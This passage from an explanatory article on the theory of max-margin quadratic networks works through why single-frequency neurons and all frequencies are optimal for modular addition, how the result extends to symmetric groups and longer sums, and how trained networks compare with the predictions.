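(p/2) · Σ_k (A_k² + B_k² + C_k²) = 1

The phases do not appear in this condition, so they can be chosen freely. The best choice makes every cosine in s equal to 1, which requires α_k + β_k = χ_k, the phase relation in the theorem.

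The heights do cost something. Let t_k be the share of the neuron's squared length that goes to frequency k, so that the shares add up to 1. For a given share, the product of the three heights is largest when they are equal, and each is then √(2t_k/(3p)). This follows from the inequality between geometric and quadratic means. Putting these heights into s gives

s = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)) · Σ_k t_k^(3/2)

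The first factor is the constant in the theorem. The sum equals 1 if one frequency has the whole share and is less than 1 otherwise, because t^(3/2) < t when 0 < t < 1. So S equals the theorem's value for γ*, and only single-frequency neurons with equal heights and matching phases reach it.

If a neuron spreads its squared length equally over F frequencies, the sum is F · (1/F)^(3/2) = 1/√F.

| Division of the squared length | Contribution relative to the best neuron |
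|---|---|
| One frequency | 1 |
| 90% on one frequency, 10% on another | 0.89 |
| Two frequencies equally | 0.71 |
| Four frequencies equally | 0.50 |
| All 56 frequencies equally (p = 113) | 0.13 |

Mixing frequencies lowers a neuron's contribution because each frequency contributes the product of three heights, while the limit is on their squares. Halving a frequency's share of that limit divides each of its heights by √2, so their product falls to 35% of what it was. Two frequencies with half shares therefore contribute only 71% as much as one with the full share. If the contribution were a product of two heights, each half share would contribute exactly half, and a neuron could mix frequencies without lowering the total.

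A neuron in a lookup network contributes about as much as the last row of the table shows, because a spike at a single number contains all frequencies equally. At larger p the spike is spread over more frequencies, so such a neuron contributes even less relative to a single-frequency neuron.

### Eight neurons for each frequency

The argument so far does not show that a network can reach the bound. A single neuron of the best kind contributes the full amount S, but it cannot solve the task by itself. The factor (u(a) + v(b))² is never negative, so the neuron ranks the answers in the same order for every input. With all phases at zero, it always gives answer 0 the highest logit, which is right for only p of the p² pairs. Its class-weighted margin is as large as possible on average, but high on some pairs and low on others.

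Squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. These make up the 60% of the neuron's variation that does not depend on a + b, and they have to cancel between neurons.

Two neurons can cancel each other's squares exactly. For any numbers x, y and z,

(x + y)² · z + (x − y)² · (−z) = 4xyz

so a pair of quadratic neurons can compute a product of three waves with nothing left over. Applying the addition formula twice shows which products we need. If a, b and c stand for the angles 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p, then

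cos(a + b − c) = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b cos c + sin a cos b sin c + cos a sin b sin c

Morwani and colleagues use a pair of neurons for each of the four products, so each frequency uses eight neurons. The table lists the waves in u, v and w.

| Product | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| cos a cos b cos c | cos, cos, cos | cos, −cos, −cos |
| −sin a sin b cos c | −sin, sin, cos | −sin, −sin, −cos |
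| sin a cos b sin c | sin, cos, sin | sin, −cos, −sin |
| cos a sin b sin c | cos, sin, sin | cos, −sin, −sin |

All eight neurons are of the best kind. A sine or a negative cosine is a cosine with a different phase, and the phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron. For example, the phases of the second neuron in the first row are 0, π and π. Together, the eight neurons output 4λ³ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

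The network has eight neurons of equal length for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) in total. Its logits are 4λ³ times a sum of cosines over all frequencies. This sum is (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every wrong answer, as in the bottom row of the earlier table for p = 7. Because all the wrong answers have the same logit, the class-weighted margin equals the true margin. The margin is also the same for every input, so the uniform distribution has weight only where the margin is smallest. The network and the uniform distribution therefore form a certificate pair.

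We can check the constant directly. The correct logit exceeds each wrong one by 4λ³ · p/2. The cubed lengths of the 4(p − 1) neurons must add up to 1, so each is 1/(4(p − 1)), which makes λ³ equal to (2/(3p))^(3/2) / (4(p − 1)). The margin is then

4λ³ · p/2 = (2/(3p))^(3/2) · p / (2(p − 1)) = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

(The appendix by Morwani and colleagues gives the sum of cosines for a wrong answer as 0 instead of −1/2. The wrong answers would tie either way, but only −1/2 produces the margin that the theorem states.)

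Eight neurons per frequency are convenient but not necessary. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) constructs exact solutions with six. In one version, three neurons have the phases (r, r, 2r) for r = 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3. Each has a partner with the signs of v and w reversed, which cancels the squared terms. Summing over the three values of r cancels the remaining unwanted waves, and the six neurons together output 3λ³ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

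These six neurons are also of the best kind, so a network built from them reaches the same margin with 3(p − 1) neurons, or 336 instead of 448 at p = 113. The proof uses the width only to guarantee that some network reaches the bound, so the theorem also holds at this smaller width. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to longer sums and notes that its general width requirement, which equals 4(p − 1) for two inputs, may not be the tightest possible.

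### Why no frequency can be missing

The network just constructed uses every frequency. Any other max-margin network would also have only neurons of the best kind, but it might omit some frequencies. To rule this out, Morwani and colleagues look at the logits that any max-margin network must produce.

For every such network, the average of the true margin g is at least γ*, and the average of the class-weighted margin g′ is at most γ*. Since g′ is never below g, the two must be equal on every input. All the wrong answers therefore tie, and the correct answer beats them by exactly γ*, whichever pair of numbers the network receives. In a formula,

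logit of c = F(a, b) + γ* · (1 if c is the correct answer, otherwise 0)

where F(a, b) is the common logit of the wrong answers.

The last factor is a spike at c = a + b. Like the list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) considered earlier, it contains every frequency at the same height:

1/p + (2/p) · Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

F does not depend on c, so it cannot add or cancel any of these cosines. The network's logits must therefore contain each of them with amplitude 2γ*/p.

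Only neurons of frequency k can produce the cosine for frequency k. In a neuron's output, only the term 2u(a)v(b)w(c) depends on a, b and c together, since u(a)²w(c) lacks b and v(b)²w(c) lacks a. The waves in that term all have the neuron's own frequency. If no neuron had frequency k, the required cosine would be missing, so every frequency must occur in some neuron.

This argument also shows how the norm is divided among the frequencies, which is not part of the theorem. A neuron with waves of height λ produces the useful cosine with height λ³/2. The total height of this cosine must be the same for every frequency, so the sum of λ³ over a frequency's neurons, and therefore the sum of their cubed lengths, is the same for all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Each frequency's share can be divided among its neurons in many ways.

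Although each neuron does best with one frequency, the network as a whole needs all of them to reach the largest margin. A network with a single frequency would still answer every pair correctly, but by a smaller margin. If it uses neurons of the best kind and cancels the unwanted waves, its normalized margin is γ* multiplied by (1 − cos(2π/p)) · (p − 1)/p, which is about 32% of γ* for p = 7 and about 0.15% for p = 113. Its average class-weighted margin is the same as with all frequencies, so the margin shrinks only because the wrong answers get uneven scores.

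### The same gap on every input

In a max-margin network, the correct logit exceeds every wrong logit by the same amount, and that amount is the same for every input. If the correct answer is 50, for example, 51 and 7 get the same logit.

All max-margin networks of a given norm therefore assign the same probabilities to the answers, regardless of their number of neurons or their phases. The common logit F(a, b) cancels in the softmax, so if the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the others by G, the correct answer gets probability e^G / (e^G + p − 1) and the wrong answers share the rest equally.

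A lookup network can produce exactly the same gaps, but with a larger L2,3 norm. The waves are therefore a property of the weights and need not appear in the network's answers. The theorem identifies the weights with the smallest norm that favour the correct answer over every other answer by the same fixed amount.

### Where the proof depends on the full table

The proof uses the full table whenever it averages a wave to zero. If some pairs are missing, a + b no longer gives every answer exactly once as b varies, so the squared terms and the products of different frequencies no longer average to zero.

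The max-margin network can also change when the training set covers only part of the table. The network then has to separate the answers only on that part, and memorizing a few pairs takes little weight norm. At p = 113, a lookup network for fewer than about 1,680 pairs, or 13% of the table, has a normalized margin above γ* on those pairs, so the max-margin solution for the full table no longer has the largest margin on them.

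This matters for grokking, where networks always train on part of the table. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, studied quadratic networks trained this way, but measured a network's size by its largest weight because of that measure's connection to Adam, a widely used training method. They proved that a network trained on roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, answers most unseen pairs correctly if its margin is large enough relative to its largest weight, whereas a kernel solution needs a constant fraction of the table.

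Their theorem bounds the number of errors but does not specify what form the neurons take. They also remark that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. So one theorem covers generalization from part of the table and the other describes the neurons for the full table, but neither does both.

The proof also relies on p being odd. An even p allows the frequency p/2, whose wave alternates between 1 and −1. A neuron with this frequency contributes √2 times as much to the average as one with any other frequency. The best neurons would then detect only whether a + b is even or odd, and no combination of them could make all the wrong answers tie. The step that averages the wrong logits would therefore need unequal weights.

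### The quadratic activation

Squaring the sum of two lists yields a single product of u(a) and v(b), which reduces a neuron's contribution to products of three heights. ReLU has no such expansion, and when a ReLU neuron receives two waves of frequency k, its output also contains waves at multiples of k.

He and colleagues calculated the effect on early training in a simplified model with large p. If all the lists of a ReLU neuron are pure waves of frequency k, the gradient for its output list also contains waves at 2k, 3k and so on, whose strength falls roughly as one over the square of the multiple. Gradient descent therefore adds small amounts of other frequencies even to a neuron that starts out pure.

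ReLU networks trained on modular addition develop periodic weights, but Liu and Lu (2026) note in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that there is no explicit solution for them comparable to the one for quadratic networks. The upper bound from averages would still be valid with ReLU, but there is no formula for the best neuron.

### The L2,3 norm

He et al. describe the L2,3 penalty as non-standard, whereas Edelman et al. call it the natural norm for a quadratic activation. Under this penalty, a network can divide its norm among equally good neurons in any proportion. The eight-neuron construction divides it so that the unwanted waves cancel.

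Under the ordinary L2 norm, the average class-weighted margin is largest when one neuron has all the length. The upper bound would still hold, but no network that answers correctly could reach it, so there would be no certificate pair of this form. Morwani and colleagues remark that one can still calculate the best lengths for other exponents, but that neurons can no longer be combined freely.

The L2 norm changes the ranking of the solutions described above. If n neurons of the best kind have equal lengths and a total L2 norm of 1, their average class-weighted margin is S/√n. The solution with six neurons per frequency therefore has a margin about 15% larger than the one with eight, while under the L2,3 norm their margins are equal.

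Tian proved a related result for squared-error loss. Some large solutions are algebraic products of a smaller solution and another set of weights. A path of zero loss connects each such solution to the smaller one, and Tian concludes that an L2 penalty favours the solution with fewer neurons. In Tian's experiments with weight decay, networks with 512 hidden neurons mostly ended up using four or six neurons per frequency. These results don't settle whether the max-margin network for the L2 norm consists of single-frequency neurons.

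### Enough neurons

If the network is too narrow, γ* is still an upper bound on its margin, but the neurons may not be able to cancel all their unwanted waves. In that case, even the best network of that width has a margin below γ*, and the proof does not determine its structure.

If the largest-margin network has few neurons, some of them might have to mix frequencies. Tian also constructed a network that solves the task exactly with only 2p neurons, or 226 at p = 113. All but one of the frequencies get four neurons each, and each group of four produces one kind of unwanted wave. The remaining frequency gets six neurons, whose output lists contain small amounts of the other frequencies to cancel those waves. Because these six neurons mix frequencies, the network cannot reach γ*. A network with 3(p − 1) or more neurons can use a single frequency in each.

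## Does the result hold for other groups and for longer sums?

The proof for modular addition relies on two properties of waves. The product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero, and a wave in a + b can be written as a sum of products of waves in a and waves in b. Many other operations, including some where the order of the inputs matters, have corresponding functions with the same two properties. Morwani and colleagues use these functions to extend the theorem to a class of such operations, and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the modular addition theorem to sums of more than two numbers.

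### Six rearrangements of three objects

There are six ways to rearrange three objects in places 1, 2 and 3. We can leave them alone (the identity), swap two of them (three ways), or move all three around in a circle (two ways, called three-cycles). One rearrangement followed by another is again one of the six. We write ab for b followed by a. The order matters. For example, if b swaps places 1 and 2 and a swaps places 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 3, while ba moves it to place 2.

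A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements a and b into an element ab of the set. The operation satisfies (ab)c = a(bc), one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. The six rearrangements of three objects form the symmetric group S3, and the rearrangements of n objects form Sn. The integers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. A network can therefore learn any finite group in the same way as modular addition, by receiving a and b in one-hot form and scoring every element c as a candidate for ab.

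### Matrices in place of waves

A representation R assigns a square matrix R(g) to every element g so that R(ab) = R(a)R(b). Its dimension d is the number of rows in each matrix. S3 has a trivial representation, which assigns 1 to everything, and a sign representation, which assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the other three elements. A third comes from labelling the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3. Each rearrangement is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix.

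The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates also represent S3. They leave the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so a change of coordinates splits them into the trivial representation and the triangle one. A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates can split it. S3 has just the three irreducible representations above, and their squared dimensions add up to the number of elements: 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

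The entry of R(g) in a fixed row and column, taken for every g, gives a list of six numbers. The three representations supply six such lists, and if we multiply any two of them entry by entry, the products average to zero. Every list of weights is a sum of multiples of these six, just as every list of p numbers is a sum of waves. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by 2πka/p, and their entries are the cosines and sines of frequency k.

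The character χ_R(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of R(g). It is the same for all elements of a conjugacy class.

| Representation | Identity | Three swaps | Two three-cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 0 | −1 |

For other groups, the character χ_R(abc⁻¹) of a representation R replaces cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and the character has its largest value, d, the dimension of R. Adding the non-trivial irreducible characters, each multiplied by its dimension, gives |G| − 1 at the identity and −1 everywhere else, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. For S3, the sums are 1 + 4 = 5 for the identity, −1 + 0 = −1 for swaps and 1 − 2 = −1 for three-cycles. A network that combines all the representations with these weights gives every wrong answer the same score, as the sum of all cosines does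 for modular addition.

### The theorem for groups

Morwani and colleagues again consider the quadratic network, the full table and the L2,3 norm. They assume that real matrices can express all the irreducible representations, which is true of every symmetric group. (It is false for addition modulo an odd p, so the earlier theorem is not a special case of this one.) If the network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons and the characters satisfy a condition explained below, the largest normalized margin is

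γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5)

Both sums run over the non-trivial irreducible representations. In every network that reaches γ*, each active neuron uses a single non-trivial representation for all three of its lists, and every non-trivial representation occurs in some neuron.

The nontrivial irreducible representations of S3 have dimensions 1 and 2, so the theorem requires 2 × (1 + 8) = 18 neurons, and the margin is 2/(3√18 × (1 + 2^2.5)), or about 0.024.

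| Group | Elements | Dimensions | Sufficient width | γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 1, 2 | 18 | 0.024 |
| S4 | 24 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 126 | 0.0021 |
| S5 | 120 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1,190 | 0.00013 |

The width comes from expanding χ_R(abc⁻¹) as the trace of a matrix product. The expansion has d³ terms, each the product of one entry of R(a), one of R(b) and one of R(c), and two quadratic neurons compute each term exactly.

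The matching phases also have a counterpart. Up to a common factor, the lists of a best neuron are

u(a) = x · R(a)y, v(b) = y · R(b)z, w(c) = x · R(c)z

where x, y and z are directions in d-dimensional space and the dot is the ordinary dot product. The direction y must be the same in u and v, x the same in u and w, and z the same in v and w. Otherwise the directions are free, and every choice gives the neuron the same average class-weighted margin.

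### The condition on characters

For modular addition, the proof subtracts the plain average of the wrong logits. If we do the same here, the largest contribution of a neuron is proportional to 1/√d, so in S3 a neuron with the sign representation can contribute 1.41 times as much as one with the triangle representation. The best neurons would then detect only whether ab involves an even or odd number of swaps. Modular addition has the same problem when p is even.

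Morwani and colleagues solve it with unequal weights. In S3, each of the three wrong answers that differ from the correct one by a swap gets a weight of 15%, and each of the two that differ by a three-cycle gets 27%. A sign neuron gives the three-cycle answers the same score as the correct answer, so the extra weight on them reduces its contribution, just enough that the two kinds of neuron tie.

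The weights have to be positive, which requires

Σ d^1.5 · χ_R(C) < 0

for every class C other than the identity, summing over the non-trivial representations. For S3 the sum is −1 for swaps and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for three-cycles. S4 and S5 also satisfy the condition, though S5 does so only narrowly: for rearrangements that move all five objects around in a circle, the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.70 = −0.30. In S6, the sum for the elements that cycle five objects and leave the sixth in place is 1 − 27 − 27 + 64 = 11, so the theorem does not apply.

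When the condition fails, the same method can still work with only some of the representations and classes. Morwani and colleagues give linear equations for the weights on the wrong answers and the strength of each representation. If the solutions are not negative and nothing left out would do better, they give a max-margin network. Each neuron still uses one representation, but some representations may be missing, and only some of the wrong answers tie for second place. Morwani and colleagues do not prove that a suitable selection exists for every group.

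Even in a symmetric group, the largest margin does not always require every representation. In S6, suppose we put 84% of the weight on wrong answers that differ from the correct one by two separate swaps, and the remaining 16% on those that differ by one or two three-cycles. Neurons with five- or ten-dimensional representations then tie for the largest contribution. Those with nine- or sixteen-dimensional ones contribute less, and sign neurons contribute nothing. A network that combines only the five- and ten-dimensional representations reaches the bound this weighting gives on the margin. Its margin is about 20% larger than that of the best network in which all wrong answers tie.

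### One representation per neuron without a margin argument

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the training itself for any finite group. They train a quadratic network on the full table in two stages. They first change only the directions of each neuron's three lists, then only the neurons' overall strengths. In the first stage they keep the logits small, so cross-entropy is close to a simpler loss, which is the average of all logits minus the correct one. Lowering this loss is the same as raising the class-weighted margin with equal weights on the wrong answers.

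They proved that under the simpler loss, from random starting weights, every neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). Each neuron's lists also take the form x · R(a)y given above. The proof shows that all other resting points are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero. It requires neither a condition on characters nor real matrices. They also found the predicted pattern in an experiment on a 21-element group whose three-dimensional representations are complex, a case the margin theorem does not cover.

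The simpler loss provably tracks the real one only for a limited time, and He and colleagues' proof that the finished network answers correctly covers only groups in which the order of the inputs does not matter. The size of a neuron's contribution also does not determine which representation it ends up with. With equal weights, low-dimensional representations allow the largest contributions, but in their experiment on S4 the neurons ended up with higher-dimensional ones more often. Random starting weights have more of their length in those representations, and training amplifies this initial difference.

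### Matrix products or cosets?

Researchers who studied the internals of trained networks disagreed about how the networks compute the answer. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda examined transformers and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They argued that the networks turn a and b into the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiply them, and score each c by the character χ_R(abc⁻¹). Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on S5 and S6 and concluded that these networks use cosets instead.

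A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and it divides the group into cosets. In S3, the identity and the swap of places 2 and 3 form a subgroup, the rearrangements that leave the object in place 1 where it is. Sorting all six rearrangements by where they send that object gives three cosets of two rearrangements each. On the coset account, a neuron's input weights are the same for all elements of a coset, so an input's contribution to the neuron depends only on which coset it belongs to.

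A small example shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Take a neuron with these lists:

- u(a) = 1 if a moves the object in place 2 to place 3, and −1/2 otherwise
- v(b) = 1 if b moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and −1/2 otherwise
- w(c) = 1 if c moves the object in place 1 to place 3, and −1/2 otherwise

If the first two moves happen, ab moves the object from place 1 through place 2 to place 3, and the neuron raises the scores of the answers that also move it from place 1 to place 3. All three lists are constant on cosets. They also belong to the triangle representation, since their values, 1 and −1/2, are the dot products between the directions of the triangle's corners. The lists therefore have exactly the form of a best neuron.

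There are 27 ways to choose the three places. Using two neurons for each choice makes the squares cancel, and the resulting 54 neurons together compute a multiple of the character χ_R(abc⁻¹) for the triangle representation. Adding two sign neurons and choosing the right strengths gives a max-margin network for S3 in which every list is constant on cosets. The network of 18 neurons built from matrix entries has the same margin, but some of its lists are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element.

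The margin theorem therefore does not show which of the two accounts is correct. It proves that a neuron uses one representation, but it does not fix the directions x, y and z, which determine whether the neuron's weights are constant on cosets. The theorem also concerns quadratic networks and the L2,3 norm, so it is only indirect evidence about the ReLU networks in the dispute.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two earlier accounts. They described further structure in networks with one hidden layer and tested the description by using it to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. For S5, the bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained, while the earlier accounts alone gave no useful bound. More than half of the networks had no such guarantee, so the new description unifies the accounts only partly.

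The number of multiplications is also an open question. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) treat a group's multiplication table as a three-dimensional array and look for ways to write it as a sum of few simple products. They report that networks approximate such short sums and, for plain group multiplication, effectively use efficient matrix multiplication of the kind Strassen discovered in 1969. Strassen's method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven products of numbers instead of the usual eight.

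For the triangle representation of S3, Strassen's seven products would need 14 quadratic neurons instead of 16. But one of these products multiplies sums of diagonal entries, and a neuron that computes it contributes only 71% as much to the class-weighted margin as the best neurons do. A max-margin network for the L2,3 norm therefore cannot contain such a neuron. In this case, the method with fewer multiplications needs a larger norm to reach the same margin.

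### Adding more than two numbers

To add k numbers modulo p, a network has to multiply k waves, one for each input. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* therefore replaces the square with the k-th power. A neuron now has k input lists and one output list, so its degree is k + 1. The matching norm is the L2,k+1 norm, with the exponent k + 1 instead of 3. The largest normalized margin is

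γ* = 2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2))

For k = 2, this equals the earlier value. The rest of the theorem also holds, with the output phase equal to the sum of all k input phases.

The theorem requires 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons. Expanding cos(a₁ + … + a_k − c) gives 2^k products of sines and cosines, and computing each product from k-th powers takes 2^(k−1) neurons. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies therefore needs 2^(2k−1) neurons.

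The researchers tested the prediction with k = 4 and p = 47, where the formula gives 64 × 46 = 2,944 neurons. They trained a network of this width on half of the about 4.9 million possible inputs. Almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. Runs with k = 3 and k = 5 gave similar results.

They also report that grokking becomes weaker as k grows, and attribute this to the task becoming more complex. However, they lowered p from 97 at k = 2 to 5 at k = 5 to keep the datasets similar in size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more inputs from that of a smaller modulus.

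### How many neurons a longer sum needs

The width in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies the more general task of combining k elements of any finite group in order. For addition modulo an odd number, its construction needs only (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) neurons per frequency. If their phases are evenly spaced, these neurons can all be best neurons in the sense of the margin theorem, so 920 neurons would be enough to reach γ* at k = 4 and p = 47. At k = 2, the formula gives the six neurons per frequency that Tian found.

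The shorter construction still grows exponentially, and some exponential growth is unavoidable if the neurons must produce exact products. Marchetti and colleagues cite a result from algebra that no sum of fewer than 2^(k−1) k-th powers equals the product of k variables. Morwani and colleagues' theorem on parity, where the answer is the product of k inputs that are each 1 or −1, requires the same minimum number of neurons.

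Even so, adding k numbers is not an exponentially hard task, because the ReLU network from the beginning, which adds its inputs and subtracts p when necessary, extends easily to longer sums. One neuron outputs the total, two more detect whether it has reached p, another two whether it has reached 2p, and so on up to (k − 1)p. With a constant neuron, the network has 2k neurons for any p.

| Inputs k | Per frequency, original construction | Per frequency, shorter construction | ReLU network, in total |
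|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 512 | 96 | 10 |

The required width grows exponentially because the network has to build exact products out of k-th powers in one hidden layer. In 2,205 training runs on addition with various moduli, widths and numbers of inputs, Marchetti and colleagues found that the width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly as their formula predicts. Somewhat narrower networks often found partial solutions that performed well, though training tended to be unstable.

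A deeper network does not need exponential width, because it can combine the elements two at a time. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step to multiply the running result by the next element. Its width does not depend on k. They also construct a network with about log₂ k hidden layers that combines neighbouring pairs in parallel. Both networks reuse the solution for two inputs and keep the irreducible representations separate throughout.

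They do not prove that training finds these solutions. In one experiment, recurrent networks learned the representations one at a time, and the weights connecting one step to the next mostly kept them separate, as in the construction.

For networks with one hidden layer, they can predict the order of learning with a method that Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) developed in *Alternating Gradient Flows* for training from very small weights. Each neuron that is still close to zero turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The first of these neurons to grow large then lowers the loss together with the neurons that are already active, and the process repeats.

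With one-hot inputs, the pull towards a real representation of dimension d is proportional to d^(−(k−1)/2), so smaller representations are learned first. The pull towards a two-dimensional representation is 1.4 times as strong as the pull towards a four-dimensional one at k = 2, and 4 times as strong at k = 5. He and colleagues found that more neurons learn larger representations, but this does not contradict the result, because they counted neurons after training from larger starting weights and did not measure the order of learning.

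## Do trained networks reach the predicted solution, and how many frequencies do they use?

The proofs identify the best network but do not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. In experiments that match the theorem's conditions, gradient descent comes very close to it. With other architectures, trained networks often use only a few frequencies, and there is no agreed explanation.

### Training under the theorem's conditions

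Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons, more than the 280 that the theorem requires, on the full addition table for p = 71. They used a weak L2,3 penalty and ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the fit improves, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2. The normalized margin approached its theoretical maximum, about 0.00046 for this p.

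They also checked the form of the neurons by computing what share of the power (squared wave height) in each neuron's input list belonged to the strongest frequency. This share varied randomly from neuron to neuron before training and was almost exactly 1 for all of them afterward. The network used all 35 frequencies nearly evenly, with about 14 neurons for each.

A ReLU network of the same size, trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, came close to this pattern, although the theorem does not cover such networks. It also used the frequencies nearly evenly, but a typical neuron had only about 90% of its power at its strongest frequency.

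The missing 10% may be due to squarer waves suiting ReLU rather than to incomplete training. A perfect square wave has 81% of its power in its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of it, so 90% lies between a square wave and a cosine. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, which reports nearly square input weights in ReLU networks, also compares the two shapes in networks built by hand for p = 97. With 64 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 44% accuracy and cosines gave 37%. With 64 quadratic neurons, square waves gave 80% and cosines gave 96%.

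For the symmetric groups, Morwani and colleagues again used quadratic networks, full tables and the L2,3 penalty.

| Group | Neurons used | Neurons the theorem requires | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 30 | 18 | 50,000 |
| S4 | 200 | 126 | 50,000 |
| S5 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 75,000 |

In all three cases the margin approached the predicted value, and each neuron ended up with a single irreducible representation. Higher-dimensional representations had more neurons, as in the construction from the proof.

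The general theory of gradient descent guarantees only that training reaches a stationary point. These runs do better, but they depend on an unusual penalty. He and colleagues report that quadratic networks often train unstably. A few neurons whose phases happen to match well at the start grow much faster than the others and dominate the output.

### What missing frequencies cost

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined mainly used five of its 56 possible frequencies. To see how much margin such a choice gives up, consider a quadratic network that has only neurons of the best kind and cancels all its unwanted waves. Let s_k be the share of its summed cubed neuron lengths that belongs to frequency k. As a fraction of γ*, its normalized margin is then

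(p − 1)/p · min over d ≠ 0 of Σ_k s_k · (1 − cos(2πkd/p))

where d is the distance from the correct answer to a wrong one. Averaged over all wrong answers, the sum is p/(p − 1) for any choice of shares. The fraction therefore equals 1 only if all wrong answers tie, and otherwise the highest-scoring wrong answer pulls it down.

The table gives the result for several choices of frequencies with equal shares.

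| p | Frequencies | Fraction of the largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | any one | 0.32 |
| 7 | any two | 0.69 |
| 7 | all three | 1.00 |
| 59 | any one | 0.0056 |
| 59 | 1 and 2 | 0.014 |
| 59 | 1 and 8 | 0.16 |
| 113 | any one | 0.0015 |
| 113 | 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.48 |

(Equal shares are not always best. For p = 7, giving 36% to frequency 1 and 64% to frequency 2 raises the fraction from 0.69 to 0.79.)

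The last row uses the five frequencies from the transformer. In a quadratic network, they would give almost half the largest possible margin, over 300 times the margin from a single frequency.

The choice of frequencies also matters. With frequencies 1 and 2 at p = 59, the answer next to the correct one scores almost as high on both waves. Frequency 8 separates these two answers much better, because its wave moves by about an eighth of a turn from one answer to the next.

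He and colleagues measured how missing frequencies affect the loss by building quadratic networks for p = 23, each with 128 neurons of fixed size. For each number of frequencies, they averaged the cross-entropy over all possible selections.

| Frequencies used | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10^−8 |
| all 11 | 7 × 10^−15 |

These networks use the same input list for a and b, so they are not the max-margin networks of the theorem. With a shared list, the squares of the two inputs leave waves that cannot cancel, and the answers 2a and 2b score higher than the other wrong answers. This halves the margin even when all frequencies are present.

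### Why about log p frequencies are enough

Suppose we draw F frequencies at random and give them equal shares. For a particular wrong answer that is off by d, each frequency k contributes a gap of 1 − cos(2πkd/p), which lies between 0 and 2 and is about 1 on average. The wrong answer scores close to the correct one only if most of the F gaps are small, and the probability of this falls exponentially with F.

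A standard estimate, the Chernoff bound, puts the probability that the gaps average less than half their usual value at no more than 0.77^F. Wrong answers at distances d and −d have the same gaps, so there are (p − 1)/2 cases to consider. The probability that any of them fails is therefore at most

(p − 1)/2 · 0.77^F

Once this is below 1, some set of F frequencies must keep at least half of the largest margin. This happens at F = 16 for p = 113, and at F = 33 for p = 10,007, where there are 5,003 possible frequencies. The required number grows like log p, with each doubling of p adding fewer than three frequencies. The estimate is conservative, since five frequencies already keep 48% of the largest margin at p = 113.

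A fixed number of frequencies is not enough to keep the margin close to γ* when p is large. For any two frequencies at p = 10,007, we can plot each distance d as a point in a square, where the coordinates are the fractions of a turn that the two waves have completed at d. If we divide the square into 100 × 100 cells, two of the 10,007 points must share one of the 10,000 cells. The difference between their distances corresponds to a wrong answer where both waves are within a hundredth of a turn of their peak, so the margin is at most 0.2% of γ*. With F frequencies, the same argument gives a limit that falls roughly as p^(−2/F), so F has to grow in proportion to log p to keep the margin at a constant fraction of γ*.

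McCracken and colleagues reached a similar estimate for networks whose logits are equally weighted sums of cosines with random frequencies. In one version, a network with ln p frequencies (about 4.5 for p = 89) has a 50% chance of keeping roughly 16% of the largest margin. The constants are approximate because the derivation replaces cosines with parabolas.

### How many frequencies trained networks use

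McCracken and colleagues then counted the frequencies in trained networks with one hidden layer and in transformers, for moduli from 3 to 4,999. The counts closely followed a logarithmic curve for both prime and composite moduli.

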